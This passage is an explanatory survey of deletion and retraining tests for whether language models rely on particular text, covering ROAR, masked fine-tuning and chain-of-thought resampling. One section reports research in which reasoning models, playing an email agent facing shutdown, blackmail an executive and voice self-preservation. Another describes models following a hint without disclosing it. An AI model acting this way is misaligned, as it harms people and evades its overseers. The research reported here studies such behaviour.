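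Deletion also suits questions about a whole sentence. Sentence (2) names a person, a month and an inspection, and changing one of them doesn't test whether the model relied on the other two. It is also useful to delete text when a document states the same fact twice. Changing one copy makes the document contradict itself, while changing both tests reliance on the fact rather than on either sentence. To find out whether the second copy is redundant, a researcher can delete it and check whether the answer stays the same.

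## Does retraining on deleted text settle the question?

Even when deletion is the right test, the effect of unusual text on the model's output can distort the score. One remedy is to train a model on thousands of texts with gaps. Another text with gaps should then be ordinary input for that model, so any remaining change in its output should come from the missing text rather than from the unfamiliar gaps.

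### ROAR

Hooker and colleagues' experiment with missing pixels was part of a test they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR checks explanation methods that rank the parts of an input by importance. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier, then use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets.
2. Replace the top 10 per cent of pixels in each picture with the average colour.
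3. Train a new classifier of the same design from scratch on the altered training pictures, and measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Do this five times, because training varies from run to run.
4. Repeat with 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent of the pixels replaced.
5. Do the same with randomly ranked pixels and compare the results.

If the ranking is good, removing the top-ranked pixels should reduce accuracy faster than removing random ones. Hooker and colleagues argue that retraining is necessary because a model treats a constant colour as uninformative only if it has learned to.

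Three popular methods (gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation) seemed to work when the original classifier was tested on the altered pictures, but after retraining, all three did worse than a random ranking on each of three image collections. The researchers also tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and replacing the rest, much as the sufficiency measure does with text, but this test showed little difference between the methods.

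A fall in accuracy after retraining is more informative than no fall. If accuracy falls, the missing pixels very probably mattered to the original classifier too. If it doesn't, the pixels may have been useless, or other pixels may have contained the same information.

The procedure requires a lot of computation. The study involved training five classifiers on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 training runs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls ROAR one of the more defensible tests of an explanation, but notes that researchers have applied it only at small scale for this reason.

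### Repeated information

Text often repeats the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a two-sentence review: "The movie is great. I really liked it." A classifier may rely entirely on "great", and a correct explanation would then rank that word first. But if ROAR masks "great" throughout the dataset, the retrained classifier can learn to use "really liked" instead. Accuracy then stays high, so the correct explanation appears to have failed.

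Their version, Recursive ROAR, ranks the words again after each round of masking. Once "great" is masked and the retrained classifier uses "liked", a good explanation method will put "liked" near the top, and the next round will mask it. Words masked in earlier rounds stay masked. On the artificial dataset Hooker and colleagues used, which has four informative measurements, Recursive ROAR matched the known correct result and ordinary ROAR did not. On a set of diabetes medical records, which contain a lot of repetition, only the recursive version showed that gradients were a faithful explanation.

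Madsen and colleagues tested four explanation methods on eight datasets and summarised each result as a ratio of areas on a graph of performance against the share of words masked:

score = (area between the random curve and the method's curve) / (area between the random curve and the performance with every word masked)

A score of zero means the ranking was no better than chance. Integrated gradients scored 56.7 per cent for RoBERTa on SNLI, the sentence-pair task, but −13.9 per cent for an older type of network on the same data. A method that explains one model well may therefore fail on another.

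The recursive step can also help without retraining when two sentences state the same fact and leave-one-out scoring gives each a score of zero. Deleting one and rescoring the remaining sentences will give the other a nonzero score.

#### When the gaps give away the answer

Retraining introduces its own problem, because the new model can learn from where the gaps are. If an explanation method identifies "bad" as a sign of a negative review, ROAR masks "bad" in negative reviews but may leave it in positive ones, such as "not bad at all". Then "bad" indicates a positive review in the altered dataset. Madsen and colleagues saw performance rise slightly in one experiment after more words were masked, and attributed the rise to this kind of leak. They say the leak can make an explanation look worse than it is, but not better.

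Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (ROAR), found a different fault in image tests. They processed importance maps in ways that couldn't add information about the classifier, yet ROAR scores often improved. The test favoured blurry maps, so a better score doesn't by itself show that a map contains more information about the classifier.

In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) choose the training gaps at random to avoid leaks from the explanation. They fine-tune a copy of the model once, and during testing they never remove more of an input than they did during this training. To check the method, they added increasing amounts of noise to a good explanation, which gave them a set of explanations whose correct ranking they knew. Their measure recovered that ranking better than earlier measures on images, time series and text. But it still tests a fine-tuned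 copy rather than the original model, and the models were classifiers.

### How much information did the deletion remove?

O'Connor and Andreas (2021) provide the clearest demonstration with language models in *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* To find out what a model gains from text several hundred words back, they compared training on altered text with altering the text only at test time. Their models used the GPT-2 design and were trained on about 103 million words of Wikipedia, so the results are dated, but the comparison is still useful for understanding what retraining can show.

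#### Usable information

They measured what a model can extract from a text, which may be less than the text contains. Their example is a hashed password, a scrambled code made from the original. In principle the code narrows the password down to a few possibilities, but no practical program can recover the password from it, so it doesn't help a model predict the password.

The usable information that a context X provides about the next word Y is

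I(X → Y) = (lowest loss without X) − (lowest loss with X)

Loss is the average surprisal of the next word. Each of the two minimums is the lowest loss that any model of a chosen type can reach, so in practice the researchers train one model without X and another with it, then compare their losses on new text.

The ablated-information ratio gives the share of this benefit that an alteration destroys:

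ratio = (loss with altered context − loss with full context) / (loss with no extra context − loss with full context)

Each of the three losses comes from a model trained on the corresponding kind of context. Suppose the loss is 3.20 with no extra context, 3.00 with the full context and 3.04 when the context contains only nouns (these numbers are invented). Keeping only the nouns raises the loss by 0.04, and removing the extra context entirely raises it by 0.20, so the ratio is 0.04 / 0.20, or 0.2. A ratio of 0 means the alteration removed nothing the model could use, and a ratio of 1 means the altered context helped no more than having no extra context.

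#### What the models could do without

O'Connor and Andreas altered 512 tokens of context and left the following text intact. They measured loss over the next 256 tokens (the mid-range condition) and over the 256 tokens after that (the long-range condition).

Keeping only the nouns removed just 20 per cent of the usable information in the mid-range condition, and keeping the verbs as well reduced the loss to 13 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the nouns-only loss as less than 15 per cent, which doesn't match its detailed results. The table shows the share of usable information that some other alterations removed.

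| Change to the earlier text | Mid-range | Long-range |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the sentences | 17% | 14% |
| Shuffle words within groups of three | 14% | 41% |
| Keep only names and quantities | 39% | 31% |
| Shuffle all the words | 41% | 84% |
| Replace it with the preceding 512 tokens of the source text | 55% | 69% |

In the long-range condition, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs even improved predictions. Deleting words can't add information, so the researchers suggest that the shorter text made the model less likely to memorise details of its training data.

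They then ran the test-time version, in which they trained one model on ordinary text and altered the context only during testing. In training, they sometimes replaced part of the earlier context with padding so that the model was used to it. Deleting words now had a large effect, even for deletions that had removed almost no usable information in the main experiment. Shuffling sentences had only a small effect in both versions.

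#### What the contrast proves

A model trained on contexts without function words (such as "the", "of" and "she") can predict later text nearly as well as one given every word. The shortened contexts must therefore contain most of the information that a model of this design can use. When a model trained on full text does much worse on the same shortened contexts, lost information can't explain most of the drop. A deletion test that attributed the whole drop to lost information would greatly overstate how much information was lost.

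Changing the training text changes what a model relies on, as well as how it reacts to gaps, so the contrast doesn't show that the ordinary model ignored function words. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) trained models on ordinary language and on variants with altered function words, then deleted those words at test time. The models trained on ordinary language lost the most accuracy on a test of grammatical judgement. Models relied less on function words if their training text had disrupted the link between those words and sentence structure.

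The results also provide little evidence about pronouns that lose their antecedents. A context reduced to nouns has no dangling pronouns, because the deletion removes "she" and "it" while keeping the names they refer to. The deletion also removes most connectives. Deleting a sentence, by contrast, usually removes a name and leaves the pronoun that refers to it.

Shuffling sentences is closer to the problem in the pump record. It removes no words, but it can put "She" after the wrong name and "So" after the wrong cause. Even the model trained on shuffled text lost 17 per cent of the usable information, and that loss includes any confusion over who did what. The figure is modest, but it averages over every word in the following text, and most of those words don't depend on any one pronoun. Much of that text also came just after intact sentences. One badly placed name could still change the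 answer to a question about that person.

### Using one model for the task and the test

ROAR measures new models, but the investigator usually wants to know about an existing one. An alternative is to include text with gaps in a model's normal training, then use that same model both to do the task and to test explanations.

Hase and colleagues call their version Counterfactual Training. For each text in a training batch, they add a copy that keeps only 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent of the tokens, chosen at random, and give it the same label as the original. With BERT, this lowered accuracy on ordinary text by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. When they removed random tokens at test time, accuracy was up to 22.9 points higher than for models without the extra training. It also made little difference after this training whether tokens were masked, deleted or replaced by another method.

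The same training changed the scores that explanations received. When random search selected the words to remove, comprehensiveness fell most on BoolQ, by the 24.16 points described earlier, and by only 2.73 points on SNLI, from 87.36 to 84.63. Sufficiency on SNLI changed a great deal, however. Random search could find a few words that made the ordinary models slightly more confident than the full text did, but the best snippets it found for the specially trained models left them 15.38 points less confident. Hase and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar inputs make it easier to find words that push a model's confidence to 0 or 1.

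The 24.16 points come from comparing two models that may do the task differently, so they aren't a reliable measure of the abnormality effect. The shortened copies keep their original labels even when the evidence for those labels has been deleted, so the retrained model learns to make the best guess from whatever remains. This may teach it to spread its reliance over more words, which would also make each deletion less damaging. MCal corrects the outputs and leaves the model frozen, so it can deal with a general drift towards one answer using less computation than retraining, without changing which words the model uses.

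#### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, extended the idea to any amount of masking. They left half the texts in each training batch intact and masked the others at rates between 0 and 100 per cent, chosen separately for each text. They fine-tuned two sizes of RoBERTa on 16 classification datasets. Performance on intact text didn't fall, but training took up to about twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial datasets.

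Results on texts with every word masked suggest that masked fine-tuning worked. On such texts, a sensible classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common label. Models with masked fine-tuning reached that level, but models with ordinary fine-tuning did not.

The researchers also tested whether masked texts were off-distribution, which the earlier studies had not done. They recorded the range of values inside the model as it processed randomly masked validation texts, then checked whether texts masked according to an explanation produced unusual values. After masked fine-tuning, the test rarely flagged a problem, although it flagged a few datasets with every word masked. Passing this test doesn't prove that an input is normal, only that the test found no difference.

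Once the classifier had been trained on text with gaps, explanations based on masking words scored highest for faithfulness. On SST-2, the film-review task, leave-one-out scored 171.3 per cent on the ratio of areas, compared with 40.4 per cent for gradients. (A score can exceed 100 per cent if masking pushes the classifier towards the opposite label.) But this score, like the evaluations of ContextCite, measures the effect of removing text, so it favours explanations that also work by removing text.

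### Has anyone tried this with large generative models?

The closest early example used GPT-2, a text generator. In *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021) looked for the smallest set of earlier words that would make the model predict the same next word. The words "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" were enough for it to predict "constitutionality" in a news sentence about a court case.

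GPT-2 handled such fragments badly at first. Given only the word "the" from somewhere other than the start of the text, it predicted another "the" as the most likely next word. Fine-tuning it on texts with random words missing stopped the repetition without harming its predictions on complete text.

They also explained what a model should do with a gap. If it sees the first word of a text but not the second, its prediction for the third should be

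p(third | first) = Σₖ p(third | first, second = k) · p(second = k | first)

where k runs over every possible second word. The model should average over what the missing word might have been, giving more weight to likely words. This is the same averaging that infilling performs, except that the model learns to do it internally. It therefore shares infilling's weakness as a test of reliance: the better the model guesses the missing text, the less its answer changes when that text disappears.

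Recent work has not clearly taken retraining much further. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) trained language models on long passages made of unrelated 512-token pieces. Longer passages stopped helping, which shows that ordinary long passages help because they contain related text, not because of length alone. The models had 20 and 55 million parameters, fewer than the smallest GPT-2.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried something similar with larger models but without training them. Earlier studies had found that classifiers trained on sentence pairs with a whole class of words missing could still reach high accuracy. To see whether open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters would adapt in the same way, the researchers put five solved examples without nouns in the prompts. The examples didn't help. This suggests that a few damaged examples in a prompt are not an easy substitute for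 retraining, but it doesn't show that retraining would fail, because five examples are far fewer than a whole dataset.

No published study appears to have retrained a large chatbot on texts with missing sentences and then repeated a deletion test. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar left models that generate text from left to right for future work. They suggest that such a model could learn a mask token during extra training or be told in the prompt that some content has been redacted.

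### A lost antecedent stays lost

Retraining can make shortened text familiar to a model, but it can't restore information that the deletion removed. Suppose an investigator trains a model on thousands of inspection records, each with one sentence removed at random and no marker at the gap. Many of the records now begin by naming a woman who designed a pump and continue with "She found a crack in the seal." Suppose also that the designer found the crack in 70 per cent of these records, while in the rest the missing sentence introduced another woman, who found it.

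When the model predicts who found the crack from the pump record without (2), its best possible prediction gives Ruth Bell a probability of 0.70. It might have given her 0.95 before the extra training, so the training has made it less confident. But nothing in the shortened record points to Maria Okafor, so no amount of training on similar records will make the model name her.

In the earlier worked example, abnormality accounted for 0.02 of the drop in probability, and retraining should remove that part. The 0.12 that came from dependence may stay the same, or it may shrink or grow because the retrained model interprets "She" differently. To find out, the investigator would have to repeat the comparison with the rewritten record on the retrained model.

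Training on text with unmarked deletions could also affect how the model processes complete texts. If sentences are often missing, the nearest name becomes a less reliable guide to a pronoun's antecedent. The model may then learn to rely on it less, even in complete texts. Masks avoid some of this problem because they show where the gaps are. Vafa and colleagues also preserved information about the gaps by keeping each remaining word's original position number.

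### Which model do the results describe?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR doesn't evaluate the model that produced the explanations. It also produces a result for a whole dataset, so it can't show whether one chatbot relied on sentence (2) of one record. Deletion tests can show this for a model prepared for gaps from the start, but only if its developer is willing to deploy it in that form. Someone who uses a commercial chatbot usually can't retrain it and would have to test a stand-in.

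In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) tested how well one model can stand in for another. They deleted sentences one at a time from BoolQ prompts for eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of variation in one model's results that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median r² was 0.718 for the models' answers but only 0.451 for the effects of deleting sentences.

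Part of this gap arises because two models that both answer correctly will agree on which questions to answer "yes". Among questions with the same correct answer, the medians for answers and for deletion effects were much closer. Even so, at 0.451, a typical stand-in leaves more than half of the variation in the other model's deletion scores unexplained. The closest pair, Llama 3.1-70B and Llama 3.3-70B, reached 0.826 for deletion effects and 0.956 for answers.

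None of these pairs consisted of a model and a copy retrained on deleted text. Such a copy might match its original more closely than two separately developed models match each other. But retraining changes how the copy handles missing sentences, so it might differ from the original in the respect that matters. The investigator can check by running the same deletions on both models, as long as the original model's probabilities are available.

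A stand-in model is more useful when one sentence clearly supports the answer. Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5-14B to predict which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen picked the right sentence 82 per cent of the time in the third of prompts where a single sentence gave the strongest support, and 47 per cent of the time in the rest.

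## What changes when the deleted sentence is the model's own reasoning?

A model receives a document already finished, but it writes its own chain of thought on the way to an answer. Researchers delete sentences from these chains for the usual reason, to find out which ones the answer relied on. Suppose an investigator gives a model the full pump record, asks who found the crack, and gets this chain of thought (invented for the example):

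> (a) The record says that Maria Okafor inspected the pump in March. (b) The next sentence says that she found a crack. (c) So Maria Okafor found it.

Later steps in a chain build on earlier ones. The model wrote (c) with (a) in its context, so (c) already contains the name. Deleting only (a) leaves the answer in (c) and will hardly change the output, even if the model needed (a) to work out who "she" was.

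The investigator could instead delete (a) and everything after it, then let the model continue. But the pump record is still in the prompt, so the model will probably write Maria Okafor's name again within a sentence or two. If the answer then stays the same, this shows only that the model can restate the step.

Editing can also produce a chain that the model would not have written. Without (a), the reasoning starts oddly, with "The next sentence says that she found a crack", and a chain with a "[SKIP]" placeholder is even odder. Even a coherent edit may be off-distribution, because a model rarely processes its own reasoning with someone else's changes in it.

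### Writing the chain again from one point

Resampling avoids editing by cutting the reasoning chain just before a chosen sentence and having the model write a new ending many times. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model. They took one correct and one incorrect chain for each of ten mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time. The chains averaged 144 sentences.

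For each sentence S, they compared the answers from two sets of 100 continuations. In one set, the model continued from just after S. In the other, it continued from just before S, writing a new sentence T in that position and then going on to an answer. The importance of S is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions of answers. This is the same formula as for missingness bias, where p is the distribution of answers after S and q is the distribution without S. Only continuations in which T differs in meaning from S count towards q.

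That restriction matters because the model often writes much the same sentence again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90 per cent of the continuations with S are correct. Of 100 replacements for S, 80 repeat it in other words and also lead to the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. The other 20 differ in meaning and lead to the correct answer only half the time. Accuracy across all 100 is 82 per cent, and the importance of S is 0.03. If only the 20 that differ in meaning are counted, the importance of S is 0.51.

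Bogdan and colleagues decided which replacements differ from the original sentence by comparing sentence embeddings. A replacement counted as different if its similarity to the original was below the median for all such pairs, so about half of all replacements qualify. Excluding the rest leaves less data, and the researchers warn that the estimate becomes noisy when fewer than about ten of the replacements differ. This is most likely for steps that follow almost automatically from the earlier text, such as a calculation.

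One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 needs only three bits. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached 19 fell steadily. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal and then to binary.

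Earlier studies often measured a step's effect by stopping the model and making it answer immediately. That method misses the effect of sentence 13, because the model had decided on the conversion but hadn't yet done it. Calculations had the largest effects under this method, whereas plans and expressions of doubt had the largest effects under resampling.

Bogdan and colleagues also compared resampling with a complete attention block, which hides a sentence from all later tokens and leaves the rest of the chain unchanged. They used both methods to measure how much the earlier sentence in each pair affected the later one. The two sets of scores agreed only weakly, with an average rank correlation of 0.20, rising to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider this substantial, since blocking measures direct effects and resampling includes indirect ones, but they acknowledge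 that blocking gives the model unfamiliar input. With agreement this low, an investigator could reach quite different conclusions about the same chain depending on the method.

### When the model writes the idea again

Excluding similar replacements handles cases where the model immediately restates the deleted sentence, but the model can also return to the same idea several sentences later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a way to measure this. The paper uses a scenario in which a model plays Alex, an AI assistant that reads a company's emails. Alex learns that the company will wipe it at five o'clock and that Kyle, the executive in charge, is having an affair. Some models threaten to expose him.

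The researchers tested four open reasoning models and collected 20 chains that led to blackmail from each. They call the number of attempts needed to get rid of an idea its resilience, and measure it as follows:

1. Cut the chain before the target sentence and let the model continue.
2. Find the new sentence closest in meaning to the target.
3. If the two are similar enough, cut the chain before the new sentence and continue again from there.
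4. Stop when no close match appears, and count the rounds.

They then recalculated importance with the same formula, but limited q to chains in which the idea never returned, meaning that neither the replacement nor any later sentence resembled S.

When the researchers checked only the immediate replacement, all types of sentence seemed about equally important, but sentences that planned a course of action stood out when the deleted sentence's idea was absent from the rest of the chain.

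Self-preservation statements, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", had little effect. They disappeared after about one to four rounds, the fewest of any type, and their importance was about 0.001 to 0.003. Macar and colleagues suggest that these statements justify a decision after the fact rather than drive it.

But selecting chains by what they leave out can distort these scores. A chain that never returns to the plan of threatening Kyle will seldom end in blackmail, so a high score for planning sentences is almost guaranteed. Selection is a less likely explanation for the low score for self-preservation, because it is more likely to create a difference than to hide one. When the researchers inserted self-preservation statements into chains, the rate of blackmail again barely changed.

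The threat of being shut down may still have influenced the models' actions. The emails about the wipe stayed in the prompt, and a model can act on them without writing a sentence about survival. Macar and colleagues similarly describe the result as a null finding that doesn't settle whether current models act from self-preservation. The result also comes from a single scenario.

### On-policy and off-policy text

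Macar and colleagues call a change to a chain of thought on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new text at that point, and off-policy otherwise. A handwritten sentence is usually off-policy. So is a sentence from another model's chain, or from a different chain by the same model, because it was a response to a different context.

To compare the two, the researchers inserted sentences that might discourage blackmail. These sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered the consequences, suggested an alternative, paused or questioned the approach. The researchers got the on-policy sentences by resampling: they had the model write many possible next sentences from the same point and kept those with the intended meaning. They ran the same test on a related scenario about whistleblowing.

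Off-policy sentences barely changed the final rates of blackmail and whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. The pattern was similar whether the researchers inserted sentences at points that had seemed important or at random points.

The immediate effects differed much less. The table shows how the model's reasoning changed within about 128 characters of the insertion, as a percentage of cases. "Noted" means the model referred to the inserted sentence but kept to its plan.

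| Effect on the reasoning | Handwritten | From another model | Same model, different chain | Resampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail: no effect | 24.5 | 26.1 | 27.6 | 11.4 |
| Blackmail: noted | 10.7 | 9.7 | 10.3 | 21.1 |
| Blackmail: plan changed | 64.7 | 64.2 | 62.0 | 67.4 |
| Whistleblowing: no effect | 14.0 | 25.7 | 17.8 | 7.1 |
| Whistleblowing: noted | 7.5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Whistleblowing: plan changed | 78.5 | 70.5 | 77.8 | 87.4 |

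In the blackmail scenario, off-policy sentences changed the plan almost as often as resampled ones, but they hardly affected how the chain of thought ended. The model seems to have left its earlier plan and then returned to it. Some of these changes might have happened without any insertion, since a model working through a list of emails often moves from one idea to the next.

One example suggests why a resampled sentence might have more effect than a handwritten one. In one chain, the model speculated that Kyle's lover might have his passcode and could interfere with the wipe. The resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative," clearly referred to the passcode idea, and in one continuation the model dropped that idea and considered writing to the board. A handwritten sentence, "Actually, I'm not sure about this," followed a plain statement that only Kyle could start the wipe. It was unclear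 what "this" referred to, and the model carried on as before. The resampled sentence also had no effect in another continuation, so the difference wasn't consistent.

The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference comes from naturalness. A language model's next words depend on the text before them, so a handwritten sentence identical to a resampled one would have the same effect at the same point. The handwritten and resampled sentences must therefore have differed in wording, and perhaps in content, since the researchers matched them only roughly by meaning. In a further test, an AI agent wrote the insertions with access to the model's token probabilities. These were still less effective than resampled sentences, so high probability alone doesn't explain the gap.

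On mathematics problems, the pattern of immediate effects partly reversed. Handwritten sentences had no effect in 9.2 per cent of cases, compared with 32.3 per cent for resampled sentences, and they changed the plan more often (64.7 per cent of cases, compared with 55.1 per cent for resampled sentences). Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on its context than a comment on strategy does.

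These experiments all inserted sentences rather than deleting them. They show that unnatural text can make influence look smaller than it is, as well as larger, because a model may ignore a sentence that doesn't fit. Deleting a sentence might have a similar effect if it made the model ignore the steps around the gap, but that would need a separate test.

### Deleting steps while keeping the chain probable

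In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) still deleted steps but limited how unnatural the result could be. They wanted to remove many steps at once. Replacing them would have required a capable model to write consistent substitutes, and any change in the answer might have come from those substitutes.

They looked for the smallest part of a chain that meets two conditions. The first, sufficiency, requires the shortened chain T to lead to the correct answer:

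sufficiency(T) = (correct answers in 5 attempts) / 5

The model has to answer immediately after reading T. A high value is good here, unlike in the classifier measure of the same name.

The second condition, attainability, requires T to be text that the model might have written:

attainability(T) = 1 − (PPL(T) − PPL(full chain)) / (PPL(answer alone) − PPL(full chain))

PPL stands for perplexity, which is e raised to the average surprisal per token in nats. A perplexity of 3 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between three equally likely tokens. "Answer alone" is the correct answer stated after the problem with no reasoning. In an invented example where the perplexity is 2 for the full chain and 12 for the answer alone, a shortened chain with a perplexity of 3 has an attainability of 0.9, and one with a perplexity of 5 has 0.7.

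Without this condition, the shortest sufficient chain might just state the answer, which the model could copy. Such a chain has an attainability of about zero. Both measures had to be at least 0.8.

Nikankin and colleagues tested five open models, with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, on two sets of mathematics problems. They kept only problems that a model solved with a chain of thought but got wrong in at least four of five attempts without one. They removed steps that gave away the answer, then cut each chain to the shortest opening stretch that met both conditions. This stretch averaged between 34 and 64 per cent of the chain. Finally, they deleted its steps one at a time, restoring a step if its deletion took either measure below 0.8.

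The surviving core averaged 18 to 31 per cent of the opening stretch, depending on the model and the problems. Multiplying the averages gives very roughly 7 to 19 per cent of the full chain. These figures come from the researchers' preferred method, which uses gradients to estimate how strongly each step influences later ones and tries deleting the least influential first.

Trying the steps in random order worked nearly as well, leaving 22 to 33 per cent of the steps, and it beat the gradient method for one of the ten combinations of model and problem set. Since the order has so little effect on the size of the core, a chain probably contains several different sets of steps that would be sufficient. A step outside the core is therefore not necessarily one that the model ignored, because another set of deletions might have kept it.

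#### What attainability can miss

Attainability directly checks for the abnormality effect, which few other deletion tests do. But it averages over the whole shortened chain, so it can miss a single bad break. If one word in a 500-token chain became 10 nats more surprising, or about 22,000 times less likely, the chain's perplexity would rise by only 2 per cent.

It also can't detect a silent change of meaning, like the one caused by deleting (2) from the pump record. In a chain of thought, this can happen when a deletion makes "this value" or "the second equation" refer to something else.

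The threshold of 0.8 may not have restricted the deletions much. The researchers repeated the procedure on one of the two problem sets with thresholds of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99. The core stayed almost the same size at 0.6 and 0.9 but grew at 0.99. The researchers regard the extra steps as inessential, kept only so that the text resembles the model's usual output. But some of those steps could introduce a symbol or a case that later steps refer to. If so, the stricter threshold would be better for a study of coherence.

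#### One step at a time

Nikankin and colleagues also altered single steps and left the rest of the chain intact. They deleted the step, replaced it with filler such as "Let me think...", paraphrased it, or replaced its internal activations with averages from other contexts. In the vast majority of cases, none of these changes meaningfully affected whether the model reached the correct answer. They attribute this to redundancy, since the model can recover the answer from other steps.

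With only five attempts, the test can't detect small effects. Inside the model, deletion and filler generally disturbed the activations of later steps more than paraphrase did, but all four changes tended to have their largest effects at the same steps. A paraphrase loses no information, so part of the disturbance after a deletion may be a reaction to changed text rather than to lost information.

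The finding that single steps rarely matter need not contradict *Thought Anchors*, because the two studies measured different effects. If someone deleted only sentence 13 from the finished chain about binary digits, the conversion to decimal and the result of 19 would still be there, and the model would very likely still answer 19. Resampling from that point also removes the conversion, unless the model generates it again. Deleting one step measures its direct effect with everything else fixed, while resampling measures its total effect, including its effect through the later steps it led the model to write.

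### Necessity and advantage

A step's total effect also depends on what it is compared with. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured each step's advantage, a term from reinforcement learning:

advantage = Q − V

V is the probability that the model reaches its original answer when it continues from just before the step, and Q is the same probability when it continues from just after the step. Each estimate comes from 50 continuations. V averages over every sentence the model might write next, including the original one.

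The results can be hard to guess from the text. In one chain about a geometry problem, the model wrote "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", which had no effect on the probability of its final answer. Later it wrote "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A", which led it to a sign error, and the probability rose from about 52 to 94 per cent.

Du and colleagues explain how a reasoning step can be necessary, meaning that the answer would have been different without it, but have no advantage. In their example, a model works out the value of a logical expression such as "(true and false) or (not false)". A capable model gets this right from any point in its reasoning. The step that evaluates "not false" is necessary because a different result there could lead to a wrong answer. But the model was almost certain to write that step correctly, so writing it hardly changes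 the odds of a correct answer.

They also prove how the two measures are related. If π is the probability that the model writes this particular step next, then

advantage = (1 − π) × (Q − average probability after any other step)

The expression in the second pair of brackets measures necessity. Suppose the model evaluates "not false" correctly 99 per cent of the time, and always gives the right answer when it does and a wrong answer when it doesn't. The necessity is then 1, the maximum, but the advantage is only 0.01.

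Infilling has the same weakness when its replacements restore the missing fact. A model that reasons reliably will restore most of its own steps, so those steps will have low advantage scores even if the model needs them.

Du and colleagues don't regard this as a flaw, because zero advantage correctly indicates that a step added nothing to the odds of the answer. Advantage is useful for finding the moment when a model solved a hard problem, but less useful for deciding whether an answer relied on a step, since a calculation can be predictable and still necessary.

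But necessity is harder to measure. If only 1 per cent of replacements differ from the original, 100 continuations will provide about one example. The formula also treats any change of wording as a different step. Du and colleagues didn't test the necessity measure because it is difficult to judge whether two steps differ in substance. *Thought Anchors* comes close to measuring necessity by excluding similar replacements, but Du and colleagues criticise this approach as unreliable when the model nearly always writes the same thing.

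They also object to the Kullback–Leibler divergence because it doesn't show whether a step made the original answer more or less likely. It can also be large when only irrelevant answers change. If half the continuations give 19 both with and without a step, but the wrong answers shift from mostly 20 to mostly 21, the divergence is high and the advantage is zero.

Reading the chain is a poor substitute for either measure. Du and colleagues asked language models to identify the steps that changed the odds by more than 10 percentage points. Even the best model without special training scored only about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Nikankin and colleagues found that choosing deletions by Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgement of importance left larger cores than choosing them at random.

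### When no single sentence carries the effect

Some influences are spread over so many sentences that testing one sentence at a time finds very little. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the first part of the chain, and had it complete the rest 100 times.

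The more of the chain the model received, the more often it gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, without a jump at any one sentence. Each step slightly favoured the wrong answer, and the model without the hint didn't immediately correct it. Across all the chains in this experiment, the word "Wait" appeared 30 per cent less often when the model had seen a hint. An investigator who deleted one sentence at a time would probably have concluded that none of the sentences mattered.

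Du and colleagues left the cue in the prompt and got a different result. They asked Qwen3-1.7B whether people had behaved badly in 100 real-life stories. Without a cue, 58 per cent of its reasoning chains contained at least one step that clearly changed the odds of the final answer. When the prompt said that an expert thought the person was not in the wrong, only 15 per cent did. In one example, the model was almost certain from the first step onwards to give the answer it finally gave.

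The models and questions differed, and so did whether the hint stayed in the prompt. If the investigator removes the hint, it can influence the answer only through the chain. If the hint stays, it can determine the answer whatever the chain contains, so a low score for every sentence in the chain may mean that the prompt had already determined the answer.

### The price of natural text

Resampling avoids the incoherence that repairs to a deletion never fully remove. The model writes each continuation in response to the text before it, so there is no gap and no pronoun left without a referent. The alternatives are also realistic, since the model might have written them if its random sampling had gone differently.

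When the model continues from a new sentence, the investigator loses control over what else changes. The new chain has different calculations and wording, and perhaps a different method, and the score reflects all of these changes. Lanham and colleagues' paraphrase test has the same limitation, because the model wrote the rest of its reasoning after each rewording. To find out whether the answer relied directly on one step, an investigator has to hold the later steps fixed, but those steps may already contain the result.

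Resampling also takes far more computation than leave-one-out scoring. At 100 continuations per sentence, an average chain in *Thought Anchors* needs about 14,400 continuations. Those chains averaged about 4,200 tokens, so if each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, the model has to write roughly 30 million tokens to analyse one chain. Leave-one-out scoring would need 145 runs and no new text. Du and colleagues used half as many continuations per step but still left out chains of more than 600 steps, which excluded about a fifth of the responses from their model in its reasoning mode. Macar and colleagues consider their approach better suited to later analysis than to monitoring a model as it works.

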